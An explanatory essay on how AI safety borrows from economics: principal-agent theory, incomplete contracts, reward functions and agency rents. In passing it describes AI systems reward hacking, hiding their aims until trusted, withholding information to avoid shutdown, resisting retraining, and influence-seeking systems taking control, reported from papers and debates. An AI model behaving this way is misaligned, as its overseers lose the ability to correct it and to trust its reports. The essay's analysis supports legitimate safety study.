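# Economics in AI Safety Thinking: Agency, Incentives, Mechanism Design, Races and Growth

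## What economic ideas did AI safety borrow?

AI safety is research on keeping artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm. Much of its vocabulary comes from economics. Researchers describe an AI system as an agent working for a principal and ask what incentives it has, and some treat competition between AI companies as a market failure. Economists developed these ideas to understand employees, company directors and insurance customers, decades before people could delegate tasks to computer programs.

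People who work on AI safety study harm that a system's makers did not intend, from ordinary malfunctions to humanity losing control of systems more capable than itself. They work at AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, universities, non-profits and government institutes. People who work on AI ethics mostly study systems already in use, including who suffers discrimination, whose labour and data go into the product, and who holds power over it. Many are lawyers, philosophers or social scientists, and the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency is one of the field's main gatherings.

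The two groups overlap. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026), presented at that conference, uses the same theory of principals and agents that safety researchers use. But ethics scholars also draw on political economy, the study of how ownership, markets and political power shape one another, so they ask different questions about the same firms.

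### The owner and the manager

When a café owner hires a manager to run the café, the owner is the *principal*, who delegates a task, and the manager is the *agent*, who carries it out. (Computer scientists use "agent" more loosely, for a program that acts on its own in pursuit of a goal, and the phrase "AI agent" combines the two senses.) Delegation frees the owner's time, and the manager may well be better at the job. But the manager wants some things the owner doesn't, such as quiet afternoons, and also knows some things she doesn't.

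The owner sees the takings at the end of the year, but she cannot see whether the manager haggled with suppliers or sat in the back room. Economists call this problem *moral hazard*, or hidden action, because the principal cannot observe what the agent does. The manager also knew things before he signed, such as whether he was any good at running a café. This *hidden information* can lead the owner to choose badly among applicants, which economists call adverse selection. Kolt (2026) points out in *Governing AI Agents* that both problems are worst when the task is complex, the agent has wide discretion, and the principal could not do the work herself.

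An example with invented numbers shows what the owner can do about moral hazard. The café has an 80% chance of a good year if the manager works hard and a 40% chance if he coasts. It brings in €200,000 before his pay in a good year and €100,000 in a bad one. He could earn €50,000 in an undemanding job elsewhere, and he would want €10,000 more to work hard. Hard work raises the average takings from €140,000 to €180,000, far more than the extra €10,000 he would want, so both could gain from it. But if the owner offers a flat €50,000, he takes the job and coasts, and she keeps €90,000 on average.

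A better offer has to meet two conditions. The *participation constraint* requires that the job be worth at least as much to the manager as his next-best option. *Incentive compatibility* requires that he do best by doing as asked (and, where he has something to report, by reporting it honestly). Write w for his base pay and b for a bonus in a good year, both in thousands of euros:

- Participation: w + 0.8b − 10 ≥ 50
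- Incentive compatibility: w + 0.8b − 10 ≥ w + 0.4b

The second line gives a bonus of at least 25. If the owner sets it at 25, plus a cent to break the tie, the first line gives a base of 40. She now pays €60,000 on average and keeps €120,000, which is €30,000 more than under the flat wage, even though she still cannot observe his work.

The bonus works this well only because the manager in the example does not mind risk. Real managers usually want extra pay for bearing the risk of a bad year that was not their fault. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a more drastic arrangement, in which the principal in effect sells the project to the agent. The manager would pay the owner €120,000 a year and keep whatever the café takes. He works hard because every extra euro is his, but in a bad year he loses €20,000. This scheme also fails if he fears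 that loss or does not have the money. In general, no contract achieves what the two could achieve with full information, and the principal has to trade the size of the profit against her own share of it.

The owner and the manager can also harm other people when they agree. If the café plays loud music until two in the morning, both of them earn more and the neighbours lose sleep. The lost sleep is an *externality*, a cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the decision. A *public good* is something everyone can enjoy whether or not they paid for it. If the shops on the street pooled their money for winter lights, the lights would draw customers to every shop, including those that gave nothing. Each owner therefore has a reason to let the others pay, and the lights may never be bought.

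### How the ideas reached AI safety

The underlying worry is older than the formal economic theory of agency, which came in the 1970s. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, whom Kolt quotes, warned in *Science* that people who start a fast machine they cannot interrupt should be sure its purpose is the one they really want. For the theory itself, Kolt cites a 1973 article by Stephen Ross and, as the classic, a 1976 paper by Michael Jensen and William Meckling on managers and the owners of firms.

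Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, treated controlling AI as an agency problem in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI systems far more capable than people. Its ninth chapter starts from two agency problems. The first involves only humans: a sponsor, perhaps a government or a rich backer, pays a team to build an advanced AI and needs the team to serve the sponsor's interests. In the second, the developers are the principal and need the AI, their agent, to serve their interests. According to the philosopher John Danaher's summary of the chapter for IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, Bostrom considers the first problem standard and the second, which he calls the control problem, unique and exceptionally hard. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the same chapter, adds that developers cannot solve the control problem by observing behaviour. A café owner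 can learn something about a new worker from a trial month, but a sufficiently capable AI might behave well only while it was on trial.

Bostrom sorted the possible remedies into limits on what an AI can do and ways of choosing what it wants. One of the limits was, in effect, an incentive-compatible contract. Developers would build an AI whose final goal is to receive reward tokens, which are secret strings of numbers. They would create the tokens in advance, store them securely and destroy them if the AI ever tried to seize them. The first token would give the AI 99% of all the satisfaction it could ever get, the second 99% of what remained, and so on. Each token would be worth far more than all later ones combined, so the AI would have little to gain from a long-range plot. Bostrom reasoned that the AI would obey if disobeying always carried at least a 2% risk of losing the next token and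 obeying carried a risk below 1%.

This scheme works like the café bonus, with tokens in place of euros. Bostrom himself doubted that it would work. The AI might come to distrust the people handing out the tokens, or worry that something would happen to them, and take precautions that endanger everyone. He also doubted that people could tell whether the AI's work was good for them. If they couldn't, they wouldn't know when to withhold a token, which is a severe form of moral hazard.

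The word "incentive" was spreading through the field by then, in a slightly different sense. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, wrote in its *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* that smarter-than-human systems would by default have "incentives to manipulate and deceive human operators". Here "incentives" means that deceiving people would help such a system reach its goal, for a wide range of possible goals, without anyone offering it payment.

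Two years after Bostrom's book, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), by researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, moved the discussion from superintelligence to ordinary machine learning. It described ways an office-cleaning robot could go wrong. One was an example of Goodhart's law, which the paper took explicitly from economics. Under this law, a measure that tracks success under normal conditions stops tracking it once someone rewards it. A robot whose reward depends on how much bleach it uses may pour the bleach down the drain. Another robot knocks over a vase because the shortest path runs through it. Amodei and colleagues remarked that such side effects stand in for negative externalities, which are what people really care about, since there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. Their problem of "scalable oversight" is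 close to the café owner's. Inspecting every cleaned room thoroughly is impractical, so the robot learns from signals that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and these are easier to satisfy than an inspector would be. The paper took names and comparisons from economics, but the remedies it proposed came from machine learning.

Papers devoted to the comparison began to appear in 2018. The one already mentioned, by the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, likens the goal a designer gives an AI to an incomplete contract, an agreement that does not cover every circumstance. In 2020 *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, a post on an AI safety forum, checked a well-known story of how AI could go wrong against economists' models. The economist Anton Korinek later drew a distinction that closely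 follows the café example. "Direct alignment" concerns whether an AI system achieves its operator's goals, as a manager might or might not serve the owner. "Social alignment" concerns everyone else, and it involves externalities because a system can achieve its operator's goals at the neighbours' expense. Better engineering will not settle a conflict between the operator and the neighbours. Other researchers borrowed from growth theory to ask how far automated research could speed up the economy.

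By 2026 the comparison had become common across several disciplines. Kolt combined the economics with the common law of agency, which has long-established rules on an agent's authority and loyalty. In *Teaming Up with AI*, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) applied the comparison to offices where each worker manages a group of AI agents, much as an owner manages staff.

### Why economics looked useful

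Computer scientists who worried about AI systems with the wrong goals found that economics already had formal models of agents whose aims differ from those of the people who employ them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield started from a famous theorem, which states that if markets are perfectly competitive, everyone has full information and everything can be traded, voluntary exchange leads to an outcome in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. Real markets never meet those conditions, so most economists study which arrangements work best when perfect agreement between the parties is out of reach. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield urged AI researchers to take the same approach, and to stop treating a badly specified goal as a mistake that a more careful designer would have avoided.

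In LaCroix's account of the theory, a conflict of interests is neither necessary nor sufficient for trouble between a human principal and a human agent. A suitable contract can bring a selfish manager into line if the manager and the owner know the same things, but when they don't, even a manager who wants exactly what the owner wants can do something she would have forbidden. Similarly, an AI system with a perfectly chosen goal could remain a problem as long as nobody can check its work. Kolt argues that an owner who supervises every decision loses most of the benefit of hiring someone, as does a person who has to approve each step an AI agent takes.

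*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) calls the difficulty of coordinating AI agents, which have private information and diverging goals, "structurally equivalent" to the losses economists study in principal-agent problems. It proposes that the comparison can help explain why AI agents scheme against the people who deploy them. A shared structure is a reason to ask the economists' questions, but whether their answers carry over depends on what kind of agent an AI system is, and the borrowing is most open to doubt on this point.

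### The main doubt

A café manager already wants money and free afternoons when he meets the owner, and the bonus works because he goes on wanting them, whereas an AI's aims come from the process that made it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield considered the objection that designer and machine share, in principle, one goal, which the designer chooses, so it is not obvious why the machine would need incentives. They replied that the goal a designer writes down is rarely the one the designer has in mind. Once the machine is trained on the written goal, it does well by that goal even where the designer loses, so the two are in effect opponents. This can happen even with quite simple systems that cannot rewrite their own goals or manipulate their makers.

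LaCroix puts the difference more starkly: an AI has no inherent values, and people program whatever "values" it has, though "program" is a loose word for how current models get them. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability, describes an AI agent's goals as generalisations from six things: the data it learned from, the examples and rewards of its alignment training, further rewards for tasks a computer can mark automatically, the deploying company's standing instructions, the user's request, and the agent's surroundings. On this view, nobody will know the precise goals that result. A developer therefore has far more influence over an agent's character than any employer ever had over a worker's, but still faces hidden information about how the agent turned out.

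This suggests that the ideas about information apply to AI better than the ideas about pay. The participation constraint has no obvious counterpart, since a model has no other job to go to. Incentives are harder to judge. Kolt cites the remark of two legal scholars, Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, that "robots don't necessarily care about money". Kolt also cites Matthew Oliver's point that a developer could make a program care about its own resources so that payment would influence it, but that this would create the conflict of interest that the law of agency exists to contain. Kolt adds that many failures of AI agents come from lack of competence, which bonuses can't fix, though this point matters less as the systems improve. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen leave the question more open. They write that an AI agent resembles the utility-maximiser of economic theory, with the advantage that people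 can shape what it maximises, but that its response to an incentive is less clear than a human worker's and depends on its training.

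## Is giving an AI a goal like writing a contract?

A café owner orders 100 pounds of peas from a farmer for next Tuesday and promises $200. On Monday a hurricane wipes out the crop. Read literally, the agreement still requires the farmer to deliver, and without the hurricane it would have let him send rotten peas and demand his money. Neither of them meant that. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use an order like this to show how far an ordinary agreement falls short of a *complete contingent contract*, an enforceable agreement that sets the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Under such a contract, even a selfish agent (here, the farmer) would do what the principal (the café owner) wants. A designer who writes a *reward function*, the rule that scores an AI system's behaviour, faces much the same task as someone drafting that contract and is just as unlikely to finish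 it.

### Why contracts have gaps

Oliver Williamson's Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), traced the gaps in contracts to *bounded rationality*. People try to act rationally but can foresee and work out only so much, so all complex contracts are incomplete. Drafting also takes time and money, sometimes more than a clause is worth. And both parties can often *observe* something that no court can *verify*. The café's cook knows at once that the peas taste stale, but a judge can't check six months later.

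Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, asked who decides what happens in situations a contract doesn't cover. For example, a publisher might order a fixed number of copies from a printer and then learn that a second print run would be profitable. If the contract doesn't mention a second run, the owner of the press decides whether to print it. Grossman and Hart called this power a *residual right of control*, and in their theory owning an asset means holding that right.

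It matters who has control, because people invest before the gaps in a contract show up. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, describes a power plant built next to a coal mine. Ten years later, the plant needs low-ash coal, but the contract has no term about ash, and high-ash coal is cheaper to dig. The mine's owner can charge a high price for switching, since bringing coal from elsewhere would be very expensive. Economists call this the *hold-up problem*. A plant owner who expects this may instead build at an equal distance from several mines and accept the extra transport costs. Buying the mine would also solve the problem, but then the mine's manager would need permission to try out her ideas, and her new boss could take part of the gain, so she would have less reason to come up with new ideas. The best arrangement gives control to the side whose investments outside the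 contract matter more.

This theory has a well-known weakness. The economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole pointed out in 1999 that a clever contract could reveal facts a court cannot verify. Suppose a ton of coal costs $60 to mine, both sides know it, and the mine's manager claims $80. The plant challenges her, claiming the cost is $60. She pays a large fine to a third party and must then choose whether to sell at $70. If she sells, she reveals that $80 was a lie, and the plant collects the fine. If her cost really were $80, she would refuse, and the plant would pay a fine for the false challenge. Because she foresees all this, she tells the truth from the start.

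Hart knows of no real contract that works this way, and he concluded that people are less rational than the standard theory assumes. He and John Moore turned to an explanation based on fairness, in which sellers who feel short-changed do a worse job without breaking the contract. In a laboratory experiment, buyers often earned more by fixing the price in advance than by keeping the freedom to choose it later. Hart also conceded that economists had no widely accepted theory of incomplete contracts and might never get one. So AI researchers have borrowed both the well-supported observation that contracts have gaps and a disputed account of what follows from it.

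### Why rewards have gaps

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match the causes of gaps in contracts with causes of badly specified rewards:

| Why a contract has a gap | Why a reward function has a gap |
|---|---|
| Nobody can think of every contingency | Nobody can think of every side effect |
| Thinking and drafting are costly | Engineering and design are costly |
| Nobody can describe some things clearly, or prove them to a court | No known technique can teach the system some goals |
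| The parties plan to renegotiate once they know more | The designers plan to revise the reward once they know more |
| The parties expect a court to settle disputes | The designers expect a third party to fill the gap |
| One party gains by keeping quiet | Designers hide information from the system on purpose, or a system acts to keep its present reward |

The comparison works well when goals, like contracts, are incomplete because of human limitations. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing game, and nobody foresaw that it could score highly by circling the targets without finishing the race. Planned revision also carries over, since developers can choose between releasing a system with a rough reward now and waiting until they know enough to write a better one. Strategic silence carries over least well because, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge,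 designers and machines don't negotiate a reward the way people negotiate contract terms.

Now suppose the café owner gives her order to an AI purchasing agent. Its reward is 200 if 100 pounds of peas arrive by Tuesday and 0 if they don't. After the hurricane, it could call her and suggest beans, which would earn 0. It could also buy peas that are going off, or pay ten times the usual price. Either would earn 200, because the reward doesn't depend on quality or cost. A system that maximises this reward will never call her. The farmer has the same written terms, but he also has to consider a refund, lost customers and his own embarrassment. If he puts all that at $500, sending rotten peas is worth −$300 to him, so he calls her.

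*Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade, Gillian Hadfield and colleagues, 2025) applies the comparison to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. Developers reward an LLM for answers that look helpful, and it may learn to write long answers, which can score well whether or not they help. This is *reward hacking*, scoring well on the measured reward without doing what the designer wanted. The comparison becomes strained when the paper describes the model as accepting or rejecting its contract. Rejection here means only that the model does not converge on the desired output, which is not a decision in the way that a farmer's refusal of an order is.

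### Why a shared goal does not prevent conflict

A designer and a machine share a goal only in principle, because a trained system pursues the goal as written, even where that differs from what the designer intended. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say this conflict begins when training starts, because until then a designer who notices a difference can simply rewrite the reward. They call a system *weakly strategic* if it only pursues its written reward at the designer's expense. The pea-buying agent is an example, since it can waste the café's money without a plan or ill will. A *strongly strategic* system could also rewrite its own reward, alter its hardware or manipulate people.

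For weakly strategic systems, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield turn to property rights. When the agent's decisions that the contract doesn't cover matter most, the principal may do best to sell the agent the firm. An AI cannot buy a firm, but its designer can reward it for the final returns of the activity as well as for its score on its own small task. For example, the designer of a program that labels photographs on a social network could also reward it for the size of the network, advertising revenue, success in recruiting staff and the absence of bad press. When Google's software labelled Black people as gorillas, it probably did damage in all these areas, although nobody had written a rule against it. A firm's returns are still only a rough guide to what people value, and a firm can profit from things that hurt outsiders. Drawing on the economics of workers with several tasks, they also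 warn that a strong reward for the easily measured task can worsen performance on the others.

### When the true goal makes a poor reward

In its purest form, selling the firm means giving the AI the user's true preferences as its reward. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is often not the best choice for language models, even if the developer knows those preferences exactly.

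Developers usually start from a base model, which has already learned to write, and adjust it towards answers that score well on a reward model, a second program that predicts what users like. They also penalise the adjusted model for drifting from the base model, because a large drift can produce incoherent text. A number β sets how heavy that penalty is. The best the model can then do has an exact form:

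- new probability of an answer ∝ base probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

For example, the base model might give a left-leaning answer to a political question 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the first at 1 and the second at 2, and β is 1. If the developer uses those values as the rewards, the answers' weights are 0.9 × e ≈ 2.45 and 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74, so the neutral answer comes up 23% of the time and the user gets an average value of 1.23. If the developer exaggerates the difference by setting the rewards at 0 and 3, the neutral answer comes up 69% of the time and the user's average rises to 1.69.

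Wang and colleagues treat this as a *Stackelberg game*, in which one side commits first and the other responds. The provider of the reward model leads by setting a reward for every answer, between zero and a ceiling, and the language model responds according to the formula. The ceiling is needed because unlimited rewards would push the model so far from its base that reward hacking sets in. They prove that the provider should give the full reward to every answer whose value to the user is above a threshold, and nothing to any answer below it. The threshold for each prompt equals the average value the user ends up getting. In the political example, with a ceiling of 3, the threshold is 1.69, which lies between the values of the two answers and so produces the rewards of 0 and 3.

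The café case differs because the manager's effort is a real sacrifice, which a good contract should weigh against the takings. The user does not value the base model's habits for their own sake, so the leader can overstate the user's preferences to overcome those habits, as long as the text stays coherent.

Wang and colleagues tested a softened version of the threshold by using it to steer two models of about 8 billion parameters each, one from the Qwen family and one from Llama, as they wrote their answers. Their method earned the highest average reward in every setting. In one, the base model scored 2.95, ordinary steering 3.26 and their method 3.40. They also had GPT-4 compare answers to 300 prompts. On average it rated theirs at least as good 66.83% of the time against ordinary steering, and 69.6% and 66.65% of the time against two simpler ways of rescaling the reward. These figures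 count ties in their favour, so ordinary steering still won outright about a third of the time, and the overall gain is modest.

This lets engineers use the contract comparison, but it doesn't solve the hurricane problem. The method assumes that every possible answer has a score reflecting what the user wants. If the reward model omits a preference, shaping the reward doesn't add it. In Hart's terms, this treats the contract as complete, so the only difficulty is getting the agent to respond to it.

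### Systems that might resist correction

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield are more tentative about strongly strategic AI, for which they borrow three ideas. One is Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between *formal authority*, the right to decide, and *real authority*, the ability to get one's way in practice. In their model, an employee who expects an informed boss to overrule her has less reason to investigate the options, so the boss may gain by staying ignorant. An advanced AI might similarly respond to what it believes its overseers know, and might withhold the information they need to decide whether to switch it off.

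Another idea is *costly signalling*. Employers can treat a degree as a sign of ability if degrees are harder for less able people to earn. Similarly, human correction interferes more with a badly aligned system's goals than with a well-aligned one's, so a system's willingness to ask for correction might reveal how well aligned it is. Counting the requests would not be enough, because a system could ask only about matters on which it already agreed with its overseers.

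The last idea is renegotiation. A designer who discovers a better reward after deployment is like the power plant that has discovered ash in its coal. If the system does well under the old reward and can resist the change, the designer may have to compensate it, and the amount depends on how well it would have done under the original reward. Developers do not normally face this problem today, since they own their models and can retrain them. But Hart notes that buying the mine achieves little if its manager is indispensable. Similarly, owning a model helps a developer less if nobody can tell that the model needs retraining, or if too much already depends on it.

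### Learning the unwritten terms

The $500 that kept the farmer honest was not written in his contract. Courts read *implied terms* into agreements, customers stop buying from people who cheat, and most people dislike feeling ashamed. According to *The Law and Economics of Incomplete Contracts*, the law typically has a limited role in many relationships, partly because courts often lack the information to judge what the parties did.

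Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mainly propose that AI systems should learn to fill gaps from the same sources. They think giving a system a fixed list of norms is as hopeless as writing a complete contract. Suppose the robot carrying boxes across a room with a vase in its path is carrying equipment for badly injured patients. It should break the vase if it must. But the vase may be sacred, and the patients may believe that breaking it will anger the gods and slow their recovery. A person hired to carry the boxes would try to work out what the people around her would condemn.

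To do the same, an AI would have to predict how a community would judge an action and count any predicted disapproval against taking it. Predicting a community's judgment differs from learning one person's preferences because norms belong to a group. Fines and lost friendships are hard to impose on a machine, so designers would have to build an aversion to disapproval into the system, much as children come to feel guilt without anyone punishing them.

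In 2018 both abilities looked distant, but the first no longer does, at least for commercial agreements. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) took real contracts, masked a term the parties had negotiated, and asked readers to predict it. Language models that saw only the rest of the contract recovered the term nearly nine times in ten. Arbel and Hoffman suggest that courts could weigh such predictions as evidence, which either side could contest. The predictions in their test could be checked against the term the parties wrote, but there is nothing to check a prediction against when nobody thought about hurricanes.

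Developers have made some attempts at the second ability. In *constitutional AI*, they write a short set of principles and train a model to criticise and rewrite its own answers to follow them. Stanczak and colleagues compare this to a contract inside the model, but they caution against taking the metaphor too far, because if alignment is a contract that engineers need to complete, the only parties are the designer and the model, and other people with conflicting values have no say in the terms.

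In experiments where AI agents made contracts with each other, knowing the terms did not guarantee that the agents kept them. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested a remedy for the coal-mine problem, an option contract that the parties may later renegotiate. This remedy had raised investment in an experiment with people, but it did not protect investment between two LLM agents. The agents were maximising profit in a one-off game, so they had little reason to act on the sense of fairness that Hart came to see in human contracts.

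*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) examined agents that negotiate and carry out agreements in ordinary language. The agents left out contingencies they could easily have described, and they broke contracts when it was convenient, even though keeping them would have secured the gains from trade. Forbidding breaches or giving the agents the incentives of repeated dealings made them more reliable, though often with a substantial loss of value. The paper suggests that reliable agents will need real institutional incentives, because the people who deploy an agent may also profit when it breaks a contract.

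## How much could people lose by delegating to AI systems?

The café owner could not watch her manager, but she avoided overpaying him by cutting his base pay when she added the bonus. If she had been unable to cut it, he would have earned an *agency rent*, which is what an agent earns above the minimum it would accept for the job. Agents can earn this extra amount because they know or do things the principal cannot check. Since 2019, people who study AI risk have debated whether the economics of agency rents makes an AI catastrophe less plausible.

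### Where an agency rent comes from

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability 0.8 if it works hard and 0.4 if it coasts. Hard work costs it 1, coasting costs it nothing, and it has no better offer elsewhere. The principal sees only whether the task succeeded. She also cannot make the agent's pay negative, a restriction economists call *limited liability*. Her cheapest way to get hard work is to pay nothing for failure and a bonus b for success, where

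- 0.8b − 1 ≥ 0.4b

The bonus must therefore be at least 2.5. At that bonus, a hard-working agent earns 0.8 × 2.5 = 2 on average, and its effort costs 1, so it keeps a rent of 1. If the principal could watch it work, she would pay 1 for hard work and nothing for coasting, and the rent would be zero.

The rent grows when effort is harder to infer from results. If coasting succeeded with probability 0.6, the bonus would have to be 5 and the average pay 4, leaving the agent a rent of 3.

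Delegation can also make the principal lose value that the agent doesn't gain. If success is worth 4 to her and the original probabilities apply, hard work would raise the expected value of the task from 1.6 to 3.2, which is more than enough to justify an effort of 1. But she would have to pay the agent 2 to work hard, leaving her 1.2, so she is better off paying nothing and keeping the 1.6 she gets when the agent coasts. Neither of them then gets the 0.6 that hard work would have added after subtracting the effort.

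### Christiano, Hanson and Armstrong

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes two ways useful AI systems could take control of the future away from people. One begins with proxies, measurable stand-ins for what people want. For example, reducing reported crime is easier than preventing crime, partly because police can suppress complaints and hide their failures. Christiano expected machine learning to widen such gaps in companies, police forces and legislatures. People would get richer for a while and disagree about whether anything was wrong, while the systems became too complex for them to correct.

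The other danger comes from how developers train AI. They keep whatever scores well, and a system that seeks influence would score well because good scores help it gain influence. It would be useful and appear harmless for as long as people could recover if it turned against them. During a war or a serious cyberattack, people might be unable to recover, and many automated systems could then fail together. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, but thought it very plausible that it would do so by default.

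The economist Robin Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, took this as a prediction of enormous agency losses and knew of no research on agency that supported it. He found it plausible that losses grow roughly in proportion to how much people delegate. If people delegate twice as much and get twice the value, agents collect about twice the rent, and people still come out ahead. Economists had found that agency problems get worse when actions are hidden, results are noisy, or agents are hard to replace or can easily coordinate, but had not found that smarter agents make them worse. Their models usually assume an agent who reasons perfectly, and the rents are typically modest. Hanson suspected, for example, that a twelve-year-old monarch who needs someone to manage the kingdom would gain from a more capable adviser.

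The assumption that an agent reasons perfectly is weaker than it sounds, because the model still limits what the agent can do. The agent in the worked example has only two possible actions, and the principal knows both. A cleverer agent outside the model might find a third. Christiano replied to Hanson that these models also assume a perfectly rational principal. He added that the child monarch has more to fear from the kingdom next door, because once a neighbour hires much smarter advisers, the child must hand over more and more decisions to keep up.

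Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, answered Hanson with examples of real child monarchs. Richard III deposed Edward V of England, whom he was supposed to protect, and probably had him killed. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, lost his throne to his main administrator after 36 days. Armstrong argued that economists study agents whom courts or rivals can punish, and that the losses Hanson expects are modest only because of this. A reader objected that Armstrong had picked his cases, and that finding out whether a gap in ability matters would require comparing how often advisers depose children with how often they depose adults. That is a fair criticism of the examples, but the point about enforcement doesn't depend on them. It also applies to the worked example, where the bonus motivates the agent only if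 the agent can't just take the money.

### What Carlier and Davidson found

In 2020 Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson put the dispute to several economists, and to Christiano and Hanson, for their review *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* Christiano told them that he did not expect unusually high rents. He compared AI to a rising China, which makes Americans richer in absolute terms unless there is a conflict. He worried that AI systems would use ordinary rents to build up influence, until humans had only a small share in deciding the future or lost a war over it. Agency models don't cover this use of rents. Carlier and Davidson gave the example of an agent who spends her earnings on a gun and shoots the principal, which is very bad for the principal but isn't an agency rent.

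On this reading, Hanson's argument could be correct and still leave most of the danger unaddressed. The size of the rents would still matter, because an AI that earned none would have few resources for building influence. Carlier and Davidson suggested measuring an AI's rent as the extra computing power it can use for its own purposes. Some systems could not save any computing power, because their operators switch them off after each task. Hanson pointed out that the owners of AI systems might take most of what the systems earn, as slave owners did.

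Carlier and Davidson also explained why existing models say little about AI in either direction:

- **Smarter agents.** After a long search, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Hanson had said that such models exist and show no huge extra rents, but a reader who checked three papers he offered found that none fitted the description.
- **Brittle results.** Small changes in the assumptions can change the answer, as when one different probability tripled the rent in the worked example. A standard textbook admits that economists have very few general results about the best contract.
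- **Enforcement.** Most models assume that a court will enforce the contract. Carlier and Davidson expected people to stop using AI systems if they could not enforce agreements with them. A reader doubted this, since people might carry on as long as the losses looked small next to the benefits.

The finding about smarter agents is weaker than it looks because it is based on the two researchers' failure to find papers, and they did not explain how they searched.

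Hanson objected in the comments that the review had misdescribed him by saying he believed the economics gives strong evidence against very high rents. He said he had claimed only that the burden of argument lies with anyone who thinks AI is radically different from the cases economists have studied. He also said critics could make the complaint about brittle results against any theory in any field. The correction matters because Christiano's side could meet a burden of argument with a good model, but would have to outweigh strong evidence.

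Wei Dai, another commenter, asked why agency rents should exist, since many agents competing for a job should underbid each other until no rent is left. Davidson answered that rents come from imperfect monitoring, because a principal who could see everything would punish coasting. He and Carlier softened their claim that "agents will get some rents" to say that AI agents "could" get some. Wei Dai still wanted a model in which the rent did not come from a lack of competitors.

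The worked example is such a model. Suppose a rival agent offers to do the job for a bonus of 2. The principal should refuse, because at that bonus the rival would gain 0.8 by coasting and only 0.6 by working hard. Competition therefore cannot push the bonus below 2.5. Agents could compete the rent away by paying an entry fee of 1, but limited liability rules this out. Limited liability is a good assumption for an AI system, which normally has no savings. The cost of effort is harder to apply, since it is unclear what a model gives up by working hard. Competition would help if the principal could pick an agent with a milder incentive problem, but copies of one model all have the same problem.

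### Actions the principal never thought of

Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described a different kind of catastrophe, in which a very capable AI does terrible harm while carrying out its task. Agency rents would be enormous in this case. Carlier and Davidson cite an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a machine to reverse ocean acidification. The machine succeeds with a chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and everyone slowly suffocates.

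Nearly all agency models exclude this case by assuming that the principal knows everything the agent could do. The economist Daniel Garrett told Carlier and Davidson that it would be easy to write a model in which a principal unknowingly rewards an agent for killing everyone. The conclusion follows so directly from the assumptions that economists have had little reason to write one, so the absence of such disasters from economic models isn't evidence that they can't happen. Carlier and Davidson doubted that models of *unawareness*, in which one party cannot conceive of some possibilities, would teach much about AI. Hanson disagreed, pointing out that supply and demand is a useful model even though its conclusions follow quite directly from its assumptions.

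Later work partly supports Hanson. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025) studies a buyer who does not know how cheaply some suppliers can work. Suppose she believes that a builder's costs are either €80 or €100 a day, and it has never occurred to her that a new technique could cut them to €50. Any builder may tell her about the technique before she makes an offer. Francetich and Schipper prove that if she is unaware only of cheaper suppliers, no supplier will tell her about them. The €50 builder earns more from an offer meant for less efficient builders, and the others would look worse by comparison. If she is unaware only of more expensive suppliers, those suppliers will tell her, because otherwise she would offer them too little to take the job.

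This result is less obvious than Garrett's and bears on AI. If developers underestimate what a system can do, a system that gains from their low expectations has no reason to correct them, and less capable systems would not volunteer the information either. However, Francetich and Schipper assume agents who care about pay, and the buyer in their model loses only some money. In most of the earlier models they survey, the principal is more aware than the agent. In one exception, by Lei and Zhao, principals who are unaware of more contingencies delegate a larger set of projects.

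### New models of AI agents

The 2019 argument was about future machines, but by 2026 researchers were applying principal-agent theory to language models that supervise other language models. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, January 2026) explains why the subordinate models have information that their supervisor lacks. The supervisor cannot take in everything they have read, cannot interpret their internal calculations, and may never see their reasoning. Experiments had also shown models pursuing goals that nobody gave them.

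Rauba and colleagues define scheming as deliberately withholding or distorting information to advance a goal that conflicts with the principal's, and they sort it into two economic problems. A deployed model that secretly works against its instructions is a case of moral hazard. A model that hides its aims until people trust it is a case of hidden information, like a seller who conceals a used car's faults until the sale. They admit that the line between the two is blurred because it is unclear when a model enters a contract, and they suggest treating its public release as that moment. Sorting the cases helps a developer choose between monitoring a model's actions and testing its character before release, but it does not show how large the losses would be.

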